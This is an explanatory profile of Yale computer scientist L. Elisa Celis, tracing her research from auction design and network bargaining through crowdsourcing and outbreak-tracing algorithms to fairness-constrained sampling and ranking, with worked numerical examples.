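# L. Elisa Celis: from algorithmic game theory to fairness research at Yale

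## Doctoral research on auctions and bargaining, to 2012

L. Elisa Celis, a computer scientist at Yale University, began her research in the theory of markets. Her doctoral field was algorithmic game theory, the study of computation in markets and other systems with self-interested participants. She now works mainly on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions come to favour some social groups over others and how to prevent it.

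- Before 2009: bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics, Harvey Mudd College
- 2012: doctorate in computer science, University of Washington
- From 2012: research scientist at Xerox Research, where she came to head the company's worldwide research on crowdsourcing and human computation
- By 2018: senior research scientist at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne
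- Since 2019: Yale University, Department of Statistics and Data Science

Information on Celis's degrees and her posts up to EPFL comes from PyData's conference biography, *Elisa Celis*. Shelton (2019) reported in *Elisa Celis and the fight for fairness in artificial intelligence* that by November 2019 she was teaching a new undergraduate course at Yale.

Celis's doctoral adviser was Anna Karlin, a University of Washington professor who works on algorithms and game theory, according to *L. Elisa Celis, Ph.D*, an entry in Academic Tree, a database of academic lineages. Her thesis, *Information Economics in the Age of e-Commerce*, examines what happens to markets when information becomes plentiful or costs something to get. It covers three cases: advertisers who know a lot about the person viewing a page, buyers who must pay to find out what an item is worth to them, and networks of people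 who bargain over exchanges. The first two are based on auction theory from 1981.

### Second-price auctions and virtual values

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. The seller may also set a reserve price, the lowest price at which the item can sell. If only one bid meets the reserve, the winner pays the reserve.

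How high should the reserve be? Suppose a seller faces one buyer, whose value comes from a distribution F with density f. At a price of v the buyer accepts with probability 1 − F(v). If the seller lowers the price slightly, buyers with values around v start to buy, which brings in about v × f(v) for each unit of price cut. The same cut loses 1 − F(v) on the buyers who would have paid the old price anyway. The difference, divided by f(v), is the virtual value:

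v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is 2v − 1, which is negative when v is below one half. Selling to a buyer whose value is below one half therefore costs the seller more than it earns, so the right reserve price is one half.

Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that a seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner if bidders have independent private values and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing. The best auction therefore awards the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, if that is positive. When all bidders draw from the same distribution and virtual value rises with a bidder's value, the highest bidder also has the highest virtual value, so a second-price auction with the right reserve price is optimal.

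The trouble starts when virtual values fall over some range. The rule would then sometimes pass over a high bidder for a lower one, and the high bidder would gain by pretending to a lower value. Myerson's repair, known as ironing, is to flatten the virtual values over the awkward range and choose at random among the bidders who fall in it. The result is correct but intricate, and the seller has to know the distribution well to use it. (Celis came back to Myerson's theory in a 2019 paper on discrimination in ad auctions.)

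### BIN-TAC: buy it now or take a chance

Online advertising made this technical exception a commercial problem. An ad exchange auctions each showing of an online advertisement as a page loads. The page's publisher can pass bidders a cookie that holds traces of the viewer's browsing, which an advertiser can use to tell whether the viewer is a good match. Good matches are rare, so most page views attract no especially keen advertiser, some attract one, and very few attract two. When only one advertiser is keen, it pays only what the runner-up bids, which is low.

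Sharing a viewer's cookie with advertisers can slightly reduce a publisher's revenue. Suppose each of five advertisers values a slot at 4 with probability 0.05 and otherwise at 1. If the publisher withholds the cookie, all five bid the average value, 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, and the publisher earns 1.15. If the publisher shares it, a second-price auction earns 4 when at least two advertisers value the slot at 4 and 1 otherwise, for an average of about 1.07. A reserve price of 4 would make a lone high bidder pay 4, but it would leave the slot empty 77% of the time and lower average revenue to 0.90.

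In *Buy-it-now or Take-a-chance* (2012), Celis, Gregory Lewis, Markus Mobius and Hamid Nazerzadeh proposed a different mechanism for charging keen bidders, called BIN-TAC.

1. The publisher posts a buy-it-now price p, and all bidders say at the same moment whether they take it.
2. If exactly one bidder takes it, that bidder wins the slot and pays p.
3. If two or more take it, they alone compete in a second-price auction with a reserve of p.
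4. If nobody takes it, all bidders enter the take-a-chance auction. The publisher picks one of the top d bidders at random. If that bidder's bid clears a reserve r, the bidder wins and pays r or the (d + 1)-th highest bid, whichever is higher.

In the example, d = 4 and p = 3.25. An advertiser who values the slot at 4 and buys it now keeps 4 − 3.25 = 0.75. If she gambles instead and the other four bidders are all ordinary, she is one of four possible winners and would pay the fifth-highest bid, which is 1. Her expected gain is one quarter of 3, which is also 0.75. If a rival has also matched and buys now, she gains nothing by gambling or by buying, since the two of them would bid the price up to 4. She is therefore willing to buy at 3.25, and would prefer to buy if the price were a cent lower. An ordinary bidder values the slot at only 1, so would not buy at 3.25.

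| Advertisers who match | Probability | Second-price, no reserve | Second-price, reserve of 4 | BIN-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7738 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 0.2036 | 1 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Two or more | 0.0226 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average revenue | | 1.07 | 0.90 | 1.53 |

A larger d makes the gamble less attractive, so the price can be higher. With d = 5 and a reserve of 1, the price can rise to 3.40 and revenue to about 1.56. Celis and colleagues prove that with only two possible values, no mechanism that reveals the targeting information can earn more. The slot still goes to a keen advertiser whenever there is one, so the randomness loses no value. The extra revenue comes from the advertisers. A lone keen bidder keeps 0.75 here, compared with 3 in a second-price auction without a reserve.

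Real bidders have more than two possible values. When values are spread continuously, bidders above a threshold buy now and those below it gamble. The gamble does some harm because the slot may not go to the highest bidder. The team worked out a case with five bidders and a 5% match rate, in which ordinary values lie between 0 and 1 and match values between 3 and 4. Nobody has a value between 1 and 3, so lowering the price within that gap attracts no new buyers and earns less on every sale. Virtual values in the gap are infinitely negative, and Myerson's simple rule fails. His full ironed auction earned 0.89 per slot and BIN-TAC earned 0.85. A second-price auction earned 0.81 if the publisher withheld the cookie and 0.76, even with the best reserve, if the publisher shared it. BIN-TAC did less well with very few bidders and added little where matches were common.

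To see whether actual bidding looked like this, the team took a 0.1% random sample of one week's auctions by a single large publisher on Microsoft Advertising Exchange. After filtering, the sample had 83,515 auctions with about six bidders each. With the average bid scaled to 1, the average winning bid was 2.96 and the average second-highest bid 1.07, so under the second-price format winners paid, on average, much less than they had bid. The estimated virtual values went up and down instead of rising steadily.

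The team then simulated other auction formats on the same bids. A second-price auction with no reserve earned 0.98 per slot and left advertisers a surplus of 1.97. The best single reserve was nearly twice the average second-highest bid. It raised revenue only to 1.03 and cut the surplus to 1.47, since many slots went unsold. BIN-TAC, with a low reserve and a gamble among the top three bidders, earned 4.4% more revenue than the auction with the best reserve and gave advertisers 14.5% more surplus. That surplus, roughly 1.68, is still below the 1.97 with no reserve, so advertisers benefit only if the exchange would otherwise have imposed the high reserve. The team also estimated virtual values from the data and ironed them by Myerson's procedure. The resulting auction is optimal in theory, but it earned less than the second-price auction with a reserve. The team suspected noisy estimates, or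 correlation between bids, which the theory assumes is absent.

These simulations treat every bid as the bidder's true value. That is reasonable for a second-price auction in isolation, but less so for advertisers who spread a budget over a week, and the model leaves budgets out. It also assigns a value of zero to any advertiser who did not bid. *Buy-it-now or Take-a-chance* (Celis, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) put the revenue gain at 11%, but about a year later Celis's thesis put it at 4.5%. The change is a good reason to treat the exact size of the gain as uncertain. Microsoft, whose exchange supplied the data, held a patent on the work.

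### Buyers who must pay to learn their own value

Unlike the advertisers in BIN-TAC, most buyers don't know exactly what an item is worth to them. *Approximately Revenue-Maximizing Auctions for Deliberative Agents* (Celis, Karlin and colleagues, 2012) begins with the example of a buyer considering a used car priced at $8,000. She believes it is worth between $5,000 and $10,000 to her, with an average of $7,500, so she should not buy it without an inspection. She can pay a mechanic to inspect it. There is a 40% chance that the car is worth more than $8,000 to her, and in those cases its value exceeds the price by $1,000 on average. An inspection that revealed the exact value would therefore be worth up to $400.

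The buyer can do that calculation because she knows the price. In a second-price auction she doesn't, and if a rival outbids her, the mechanic's fee is wasted. Whether she should inspect depends on what the other bidders do, so she no longer has a dominant strategy, meaning a plan that is best whatever the others do.

A sequential posted-price mechanism restores a dominant strategy for buyers who are uncertain of their own values. The seller approaches buyers one at a time with a take-it-or-leave-it price and makes no second offers. Thompson and Leyton-Brown had already shown in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values* that, for a single item and buyers with two possible values, these are the only auctions that give such buyers dominant strategies. The 2012 paper, which they wrote with Celis, Karlin and C. Thach Nguyen, extends the result to general distributions.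 When buyers can watch each other's dealings with the seller, it also extends the result to the revenue-maximizing mechanisms in a wider class of sales.

The argument uses two threshold prices for each buyer. She accepts without inspecting below the lower one and refuses without inspecting above the upper one. Paying to inspect is worthwhile only between them. Suppose the auctioneer asks her to inspect and she reports a value above the upper threshold. She must then win, or inspecting would not have been worthwhile. With one item for sale, the auctioneer cannot then ask anyone else to inspect, because that person might also report a very high value and have to win. Her price therefore cannot depend on later buyers. It also cannot depend on her own report, because she would then understate her value. It must be a posted price, fixed before she inspects.

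The form of the auction does not determine how much the seller can earn, so Celis and colleagues derive an upper bound. They replace each buyer with an imaginary one who already knows her value, and they limit that value to the range between the two thresholds. They lower any value above the upper threshold to that threshold, because the real buyer would refuse a higher price without learning her value. They raise any value below the lower threshold to that threshold, because she would accept that price without learning her value. Myerson's theory applies to the imaginary buyers, and Celis and colleagues prove that no deterministic dominant-strategy auction can earn more from the real buyers than his optimal auction earns from the imaginary ones. This was the first such bound to account for the cost of learning.

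Shuchi Chawla and colleagues had already shown that, for informed buyers, some sequence of posted prices earns at least half of Myerson's optimum. Computer scientists call this guarantee a 2-approximation. It applies in a broad family of settings that includes the sale of several identical units. Posted prices produce the same sales with the real buyers as with the imaginary ones, so the guarantee also holds for the real buyers.

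The one-half figure is a worst case. For two buyers with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an inspection cost of 0.01, the thresholds are about 0.14 and 0.86. The best mechanism offers the item to one buyer at 0.625 and, if she refuses, to the other at 0.5. It earns about 0.391, which is 6% below the ceiling of 0.416, so the example also shows that the ceiling cannot always be reached.

The model is simple in that inspection reveals either everything or nothing. The authors point out that a seller can earn more by settling for weaker guarantees than dominant strategies. Celis and Karlin continued to work on the problem in a 2013 paper with Dimitrios Gklezakos, and economists still study it. In *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning*, Ozbek (2025) derives a two-stage mechanism in which bidders register a plan for gathering information and pay a fee before bidding.

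### Bargaining on networks

The last part of the thesis studies bargaining on a network, without a seller. Each node is a person or firm, and each link represents the value two neighbours could create by making a deal. A player can make only one deal, and how the value is split depends on who else each player could deal with. Sociologists have run this game in laboratories, and economists know a version of it as the assignment game.

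An outcome is stable if no two players could both do better by leaving their partners for each other. This rules out very little, since two people with no other possible partners can split a dollar in any way and the outcome is stable. A balanced outcome is stable and also fair in the sense that partners each take the value of their alternative and divide what is left equally. A player's alternative is the most she could keep by dealing with another neighbour and matching what that neighbour earns now. If the deal is worth w and the alternatives are a and b, the first player receives a + (w − a − b)/2.

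Suppose four players are in a row and every link is worth 1. The first deals with the second, and the third with the fourth. The end players have no other possible partner, while the two in the middle could deal with each other. In the balanced outcome, the middle players get 2/3 each and the end players get 1/3 each. The second player's alternative is worth 1/3, because she would have to offer the third player the 2/3 he already gets. Setting aside that 1/3 leaves 2/3 of her deal with the first player, which they split equally, so she gets 2/3 in total and the first player gets 1/3.

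In 2008, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos gave an efficient algorithm for computing balanced outcomes, but it needs information about the whole network, and people who bargain see only their neighbours. Kleinberg and Tardos left open whether any natural, local process would reach a balanced outcome. *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (2009), which Celis wrote with colleagues including Azar, Birnbaum, Nikhil Devanur and Yuval Peres, showed that one does. In this process, who deals with whom is fixed. One pair at a time re-splits its deal by the formula above, adjusted so that nobody's share goes below zero.

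All four players start at 1/2. The first pair's new split gives its end player 1/4, and the other pair responds with a split that gives its end player 3/8. The first end player then moves to 5/16, the other to 11/32, and so on. The two shares approach 1/3 from opposite sides but never reach it, because every share is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two.

Convergence is hard to guarantee in general, because settling one pair can upset several others, and the process may cycle forever if all pairs adjust at once. Azar and colleagues therefore needed a measure of progress that every step improves. They list each player's earnings and, for each link, the amount by which its two players' combined earnings exceed the link's value. They sort this list from smallest to largest and add up the entries with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each re-split raises the smallest entry it changes,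 and because the weights fall so steeply, this gain outweighs any losses later in the list. The total cannot grow without limit, so the shares must settle.

The process could still settle on an outcome that violates balance or stability. To rule this out, Celis and her coauthors start from any link where a violation occurs and trace a path outward, alternating between players' current partners and their best alternatives. The path always ends in a structure that shows the players could have paired up more profitably, counting half-and-half pairings, which means that the chosen pairing has no balanced outcome. If a balanced outcome does exist, the process converges to one from any starting point and with any order of updates, provided that no pair permanently stops updating.

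Their bound on the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the network, which makes it a poor basis for a theory of how people actually bargain. In *Local Dynamics in Bargaining Networks via Random-Turn Games*, Celis, Devanur and Peres (2010) reduced the bound to a polynomial for one class of networks with equal link values by translating the re-splitting into a game in which chance decides who moves next. This translation may work because the formula for each new share averages one player's best option against the other's.

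Bayati, Borgs and colleagues (2014), in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks*, proved that a simple variant of the 2009 process converges in polynomial time. They also criticised the assumption that players already know whom they will deal with, because such players have lost much of their bargaining power. In their model, players exchange offers before pairing up and reach approximate agreement quickly. They credit Stearns with earlier work on very similar dynamics and a convergence proof for cooperative games in general, so the 2009 theorem was less new than it appeared to computer scientists at the time. Players in both models apply the splitting rule at each turn, without bluffing or holding out for more.

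## Crowdsourcing and network research at Xerox and EPFL, 2012 to 2017

By December 2012, Celis was working at Xerox. Two of her papers from May and November 2013 give her address as Xerox Research Centre India, the company's laboratory in Bangalore. She had moved to EPFL by September 2014, when *Adaptive Performance Optimization over Crowd Labor Channels* (Karanam, Chander and colleagues, 2014) listed her there and her four coauthors at Xerox in Bangalore. EPFL's repository also lists the 2014 journal version of BIN-TAC, by Celis and colleagues, as work done there. She therefore probably moved between late 2013 and the summer of 2014, although a printed address can be some months out of date.

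Her research from these years shares two themes with the thesis, incentives and decisions under limited information. For example, a company that hires strangers online doesn't know how well they will work, and health officials don't know where an outbreak began. None of the models includes limits on how an algorithm may treat different social groups. Such limits later became her main subject.

### Choosing between crowdsourcing platforms

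Crowdsourcing a job usually means splitting it into microtasks, such as copying out one handwritten form or tagging one image, and paying people online a few cents per task. Clients post the tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They know much less about these workers than employers know about their staff, because the workers come and go and set their own hours.

In *Adaptive Crowdsourcing for Temporal Crowds*, Celis, Dasgupta and Rajan (2013) measured how much performance on two unnamed platforms changed over a week. Volunteers filled in health insurance forms by hand with made-up details, and the team posted 50 forms an hour to each platform. Workers were paid one cent per form to type up the patient's name, identification number and injury. On average, Platform 1 was more accurate (96.3% against 94.0%) and Platform 2 was faster (10 seconds against 19). But over the week's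 84 two-hour steps, the lead in accuracy switched between the platforms 27 times and the lead in speed switched 26 times.

A client who wants the best results therefore has to keep checking the platform she isn't using, and each check may give her a worse result. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A player has several options, or arms, with unknown average rewards. At each step she picks one and sees only its reward. A bandit algorithm is a rule for balancing exploration (trying arms to learn about them) against exploitation (using the arm that looks best). Its regret is how much less reward it gets than a player who knew the averages from the start. Celis later used bandit algorithms in her work on fair personalization.

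One simple algorithm, ε-greedy, usually picks the arm with the best recent result, but a small fraction ε of the time it tries another at random. The team's own version, ε-smart, skips arms that are unlikely to beat the current best. It assumes that each arm's average drifts up or down in small random steps. Over n steps, the average typically moves a distance proportional to √n. The algorithm therefore tries another arm only if its last result is within γ√n of the current best, where n is the number of steps since that result and γ is a constant.

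The team set γ to 0.01. If the current platform scores 97% and the other scored 93% when last tried, the gap is 0.04, and the algorithm does not try the other platform again until 16 steps, or 32 hours, have passed.

Celis and colleagues replayed the week's data 300 times with five strategies. The table gives the average loss compared with using the better platform at every step.

| Strategy | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Time lost (seconds) |
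|---|---|---|
| ε-smart | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| ε-greedy | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| Test each platform once, keep the winner | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Pick a platform at random and keep it | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| EXP3m, an algorithm built for worst-case changes | 3.2 | 7.7 |

ε-smart came first on accuracy, but a client who stayed with Platform 1 all week would have done slightly better, by 0.08 points. It did worse on response time than testing each platform once, because that test happened to favour Platform 2, which was also faster over the whole week. The team blamed noise, since one bad result can keep ε-smart from using a good platform for a long time. Their choice of γ probably made this worse. If they measured time in seconds and kept γ at 0.01, a gap of one second would rule out a platform for 10,000 steps. The 3.4 seconds given for a random pick looks like a mistake, because it is the loss from using Platform 2 every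 time. A fair coin flip between the two would lose about 7.8 seconds.

The team also simulated up to 30 drifting arms, and only ε-smart beat the best single arm in these runs. But they list γ = 1 for the runs, and average rewards ranged from 0.5 to 1. If the listed value is right, no gap between arms was large enough to rule one out, and ε-smart beat ε-greedy simply because it explored 10% of the time instead of 3%.

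In the 2014 paper, Karanam and colleagues described a system that switches between "labor channels" (pools of workers with different locations, demographics and skills) to improve performance.

### Lottery payments and private tasks

In *Lottery-Based Payment Mechanism for Microtasks*, Celis, Roy and Mishra (2013) proposed lotteries as another way to pay workers. For example, a client could replace one cent per task with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10, which costs the same on average. They tried lotteries on Amazon Mechanical Turk and reported initial findings on the benefits and pitfalls. BIN-TAC had also used chance, but to steer keen bidders towards a fixed price.

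The insurance forms also raise a privacy problem. With real patients, a worker who typed up all three fields would learn a named person's medical history. If three workers each saw one field, none would learn as much. In *Assignment Techniques for Crowdsourcing Sensitive Tasks*, Celis, Reddy and colleagues (2016) studied how to divide such pieces among workers. They defined information loss functions, which measure how much private information leaks under a given assignment of tasks to workers.

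How much private information leaks depends on who controls the assignment of tasks. When the client assigns every task (PUSH), their method has no privacy loss. When workers choose their own tasks (PULL), the team could only prove limits on the loss. Their compromise, Tug Of War, gives both sides some control. It provably does better than PULL, and its loss does not grow with the number of tasks, even when workers collude. In tests on simulated and real collusion networks, the methods did better than the proofs guarantee. All these results depend on the loss function, so a client who misjudges which pieces are harmless on their own could still expose someone.

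### Finding where an outbreak began

At EPFL, Celis worked with Brunella Spinelli and Patrick Thiran on tracing a disease or rumour back to the person who started it. The online bibliography *L. Elisa Celis* lists papers on this problem from 2015 to 2019. *Back to the Source* (Spinelli, Celis and Thiran, 2017) assumes that officials know the network and the average time an infection takes to cross each link, but not where or when the outbreak began. To learn whether and when someone was infected, they must make that person a "sensor", for example by testing or interviewing her, which costs money.

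If the starting time is unknown, a single infection time can't help locate the source, but the difference between two infection times can. Suppose five people, A to E, are in a row and the infection takes one day to cross each link. If it reaches A on day 10 and E on day 12, the source must be two days closer to A than to E. Only B fits, because it is one day from A and three from E. A sensor that is still healthy also helps narrow down the source. If E is still healthy on day 11, the source must be more than one day closer to A than to E, so it must be A or B.

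Most earlier methods placed all their sensors in advance. Spinelli and her coauthors place a few in advance to detect the outbreak and add the rest one at a time as it spreads. Once the outbreak is detected, the algorithm lists everyone who could be the source. It then places the next sensor on the person whose status should eliminate the most candidates on average, and removes everyone who no longer fits the observations. The true source always fits them, so it stays on the list. They prove that with no limit on the number of sensors, the algorithm eventually eliminates everyone else. The proof also covers random delays, as long as each delay stays within a known percentage of its average.

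In simulations, the team placed sensors on 2% of the network in advance and allowed up to another 2% during the outbreak. The success rate was about 75%, compared with about 5% when all 4% were placed in advance. The team defined success as the chance of finding the source by picking one of the remaining candidates at random.

With no limit on the number of sensors, the method needed sensors on about 2.5% of the 3,732 people in a Facebook network, even when delays varied by up to 30%. In a network of 2,258 airports, it needed them at about 3% of airports when all links had the same average delay, but at about 8.5% when delays reflected the number of seats on each route. Placing every sensor in advance would require sensors on about 8% of the Facebook network and a third of the airport network with seat-based delays, even if the delays weren't random.

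Officials who wait longer between placing sensors need fewer of them, but more people catch the disease in the meantime. The method also needs a complete map of who can infect whom, which is easier to get for airline routes than for personal contacts.

### Learning from other people

Celis and Salehi (2017), in *Lean From Thy Neighbor*, studied a bandit problem in which each person also sees her neighbours' choices and rewards. One of their examples is farmers who choose a variety of seed each year and learn from nearby farms. They started from a standard algorithm called UCB, which gives each arm an optimistic score:

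average reward so far + √(α ln t / (2n))

Here t is the current step, n is the number of results from that arm, and α is a constant greater than 2. The second term is a margin of error, which shrinks as results come in. The algorithm picks the arm with the highest score, so it picks an arm either because the arm has done well or because it has few results.

The loss from picking a worse arm depends on Δ, the gap between its average reward and the best arm's. If the margins of error hold, the worse arm's score is at most its true average plus twice its margin, and the best arm's score is at least its true average. The algorithm can therefore pick the worse arm only while twice the margin is at least Δ, which means only until n passes 2α ln t / Δ². Each of those picks loses Δ on average, for a total of about 2α ln t / Δ. With Δ = 0.2, α = 3 and 10,000 steps, this gives about 1,380 picks and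 a loss of 276. The full bound adds a small constant for the rare cases in which a margin fails.

Celis and Salehi's version, UCBN, counts neighbours' results as if they were the person's own. If ten people all see one another's results and all use UCBN, they share the 1,380 picks. Each makes about 138 and loses about 28. When b people see one another's results, each person's regret falls from the order of K ln T to K ln T / b, where K is the number of arms and T the number of steps. Even a central planner couldn't improve on this by more than a constant factor, because b people produce only b times as many results. The benefit depends on what the neighbours do, since neighbours who always pick the same arm provide no information about the others.

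Celis and Salehi call the use of their algorithms an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain much by being the only one to switch strategies. The approximation ignores factors of order ln T, so it still allows free riding. One of the ten could avoid most of her loss of 28 by leaving the exploring to the other nine and always picking the arm with the best average.

They also considered an opponent who can set the rewards arbitrarily. Pooling results alone no longer helps, and each person also needs to know the probabilities with which her neighbours chose their arms. If her neighbours explore enough, her regret falls from the order of √(KT ln K) to √(T ln K), the same order as if she could see every arm's reward at every step.

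In *A Distributed Learning Dynamics in Social Groups*, Celis, Krafft and Vishnoi (2017) studied whether people who remember nothing can learn as a group. In their model, each person looks at what a random member of the group chose last, or occasionally at a random option. She adopts the option with probability β, which is slightly above one half, if it has just done well, and with probability 1 − β if it has done badly. If she doesn't adopt it, she sits out the step.

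In a very large group, these choices in effect multiply each option's popularity by β after a good result and by 1 − β after a bad one. This is a form of multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that keeps a weight for each option and multiplies it by a factor after each result. Here each option's popularity serves as its weight, so nobody has to store them.

The paper's guarantee for finite groups is much weaker than this suggests. With m options and δ = ln(β / (1 − β)), it limits the group's average loss to 6δ after about ln m / δ² steps, provided the group has roughly m^(1/δ²) members. For two options and δ = 0.1, the average loss is at most 0.6 after about 69 steps, and the group must have about 10³⁰ people. Because rewards are either 0 or 1, choosing between the two options at random would lose at most 0.5 on average. A smaller δ would give a more useful limit but require an even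 larger group. Real groups may do far better than this worst-case bound.

Celis and her coauthors also ran an experiment on group learning, in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016). Many websites show people the votes so far before they vote, so early votes may influence later ones. The team compared this sequential voting with independent voting for choosing teaching material. They used teaching material because they could measure how much students learned from it. Students reported learning significantly more from material chosen by sequential votes than from material chosen in any other way, including by experts. Their average test scores were also higher, but not by a statistically significant amount.

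## The turn to fairness with Nisheeth Vishnoi, 2016 to early 2019

Nisheeth Vishnoi, a coauthor of the 2017 paper on group learning, works in theoretical computer science, according to *nisheeth vishnoi*, a page of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bangalore. He was then an associate professor in EPFL's School of Computer and Communication Sciences and had previously worked at Microsoft Research and IBM Research, according to IIT Bombay's *Prof. Nisheeth Vishnoi*. His earliest joint paper with Celis in the bibliography *L. Elisa Celis* dates from October 2016 and is about fairness.

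In most of their fairness papers from these years, Celis and Vishnoi start with an algorithm that maximizes something, such as the relevance of search results or the number of clicks. They keep that objective and add fairness constraints, which are lower or upper limits on a group's share of the output. They then try to prove that an algorithm can still find the best output within the limits, or something close to it. This last step is the hardest, because the limits can turn an easy problem into one that no known algorithm solves efficiently.

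Simpler approaches can fail. If a company hides sensitive attributes, such as gender or race, from its algorithm, the algorithm can still discriminate indirectly by learning from biased historical data. If the company instead adds a bonus for diversity to the objective, items from a group that scores much higher than the rest can outweigh the bonus and still fill the results, whereas a limit holds however large the gap in scores is.

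### Fair and diverse samples

The 2016 paper is about choosing a small sample from a large dataset, such as the first page of an image search. *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (Celis, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2015 study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, which found that women made up 11% of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO", compared with 27% of actual CEOs.

In *How to be Fair and Diverse?* (2016), Celis, Amit Deshpande, Tarun Kathuria and Vishnoi use two measures of diversity. The first is entropy, which measures how evenly a sample is spread over groups:

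−(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + …)

Here s₁ is the first group's share of the sample, and so on. With two groups and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone is from the same group.

The second measure depends on how the images look. A computer represents each image as a list of numbers, or vector, and the measure is the squared volume of the shape that the sample's vectors span. For two images with vectors (a, b) and (c, d), this is (ad − bc)², which is close to zero when the images are alike.

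Neither kind of diversity guarantees the other. Suppose four photographs have these scores for the amount of indoor and outdoor scenery they show: a woman indoors (1, 0), a woman outdoors (0, 1), a man indoors (1, 0.1) and a man outdoors (0.1, 1).

| Pair | Entropy | Squared volume |
|---|---|---|
| Two women, one indoors and one outdoors | 0 | 1 |
| A woman and a man, both indoors | 1 | 0.01 |
| A woman indoors and a man outdoors | 1 | 1 |

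A standard way to draw varied samples is a determinantal point process (DPP), which picks each possible sample with probability proportional to its squared volume. In the example, a DPP that draws two photographs picks two people of the same gender 49.5% of the time. Drawing one woman and one man separately ensures gender balance, but half of those pairs have nearly identical scenery. Celis and her coauthors used a partition DPP, which allows only samples with the required number from each group and keeps their relative probabilities from the DPP. It picks a woman and a man in different scenery 99% of the time. Kathuria and Deshpande (2016) had introduced partition DPPs three months earlier, in *On Sampling and Greedy MAP Inference of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes*.

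The team tested these methods and uniformly random choice on Google image results. They took 200 images for each of four search terms ("Scientist Male", "Scientist Female", "Painter Male" and "Painter Female") and repeated each test 100 times. In the first test, they drew samples of 20 to 100 scientists and required half to be women. The partition DPP's samples were about as visually diverse as the ordinary DPP's, and more diverse than those from separate draws. The ordinary DPP balanced men and women worse than random choice did.

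In the second test, the team used all 800 images and set limits on gender only, but measured balance over the four combinations of gender and profession. The partition DPP scored highest and separate draws scored lowest. The paper gives the best possible balance as 2 for two groups and 4 for four groups, although the entropy formula gives 1 and 2. The team probably reported 2 raised to the power of the entropy, which is the effective number of groups.

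The third test showed a trade-off between diversity and balance. The team kept all 400 images of women but removed images of men until men made up as little as 10% of the dataset. At 10%, a balanced sample of 40 needed 20 of the roughly 44 remaining images of men, which left little room to choose varied ones. The ordinary DPP's samples were significantly more diverse, but they rapidly became less balanced as images of men became rarer. In 2018, Celis and colleagues ran this test again with 200 repetitions, and the ordinary DPP's lead in diversity was no longer statistically significant. They had also changed the image features and the sampling algorithm, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

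### Drawing the samples efficiently

A dataset of 800 images has far too many possible samples of 40 for a computer to list. In *On the Complexity of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes* (2016), the same four authors and Damian Straszak showed when a computer can draw from a partition DPP anyway. They use a polynomial in which each group has its own variable, say x for women and y for men. The coefficient of x²⁰y²⁰ is the total squared volume of all samples with 20 women and 20 men. For the four photographs, the part for samples of two is:

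x² + 2.02xy + 0.98y²

The polynomial equals a determinant, so a computer can quickly evaluate it at any x and y and work out the coefficients from enough of these values. The coefficients are all it needs to draw samples with the right probabilities. But the number of values it needs multiplies with each extra group, so the method is practical only for a few groups. The team proved that when the number of groups is unlimited, the problem is at least as hard as computing mixed discriminants, which nobody knows how to do efficiently, even approximately.

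The 2018 paper, which Celis wrote with Keswani, Straszak, Deshpande, Kathuria and Vishnoi, has a much faster approximate method:

1. Choose any group that still needs members.
2. Pick one of its items with a probability proportional to the squared length of the item's vector.
3. From every other vector, remove the part that points in the same direction as the chosen one.
4. Repeat until every group has its required number.

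Step 3 makes the algorithm unlikely to pick near-copies of the chosen item. If it picks the woman indoors first, the vector for the man indoors shrinks from (1, 0.1) to (0, 0.1), and the algorithm then picks the man outdoors 99% of the time.

The guarantee for this method is weak. If each group is varied enough, the guarantee limits the factor by which any sample's probability can exceed its correct value. For 20 women and 20 men, that limit is at least 20! × 20!, or about 6 × 10³⁶.

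The experiments are more encouraging. The team drew samples of 400 from 5,000 records of the Adult dataset, which lists people's incomes and personal details. Women made up 32% of the data, and requiring samples to be 50% women left diversity essentially unchanged. The average log volume was 490, compared with 489 for an ordinary DPP. Non-Caucasian people made up 14%, and requiring 50% lowered the average from 487 to 476, about one standard deviation. When the team drew from each group separately, the averages were only 410 for gender and 366 for race. The paper leaves open whether algorithms trained on balanced samples become less biased or less accurate.

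### Fair rankings

In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (2017), Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi turned to ordered lists. Each item has a value for each place it could occupy, and the goal is to maximize the total value. The user can also set limits, for every k, on how many of the top k items have a given property.

A limit on the whole list is not enough when order matters. In the survey *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) give the example of a university that interviews its top four applicants in order. Two women and two men would satisfy a limit on the top four even if the women were ranked third and fourth.

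For example, suppose a search engine has to rank six photographs. Three are of men, with scores of 10, 9 and 8, and three are of women, with scores of 7, 6 and 5. Each photograph's value is its score multiplied by the weight of its place, 1 / log₂(place + 1), because people pay more attention to the top of a list. For every k, neither gender may have more than half of the top k places, rounded up.

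| Place (k) | Weight | Most of either gender in top k | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | Man, 10 | Man, 10 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1 | Man, 9 | Woman, 7 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2 | Man, 8 | Man, 9 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 2 | Woman, 7 | Woman, 6 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 3 | Woman, 6 | Man, 8 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 3 | Woman, 5 | Woman, 5 |
| Total value | | | 26.8 | 26.4 |

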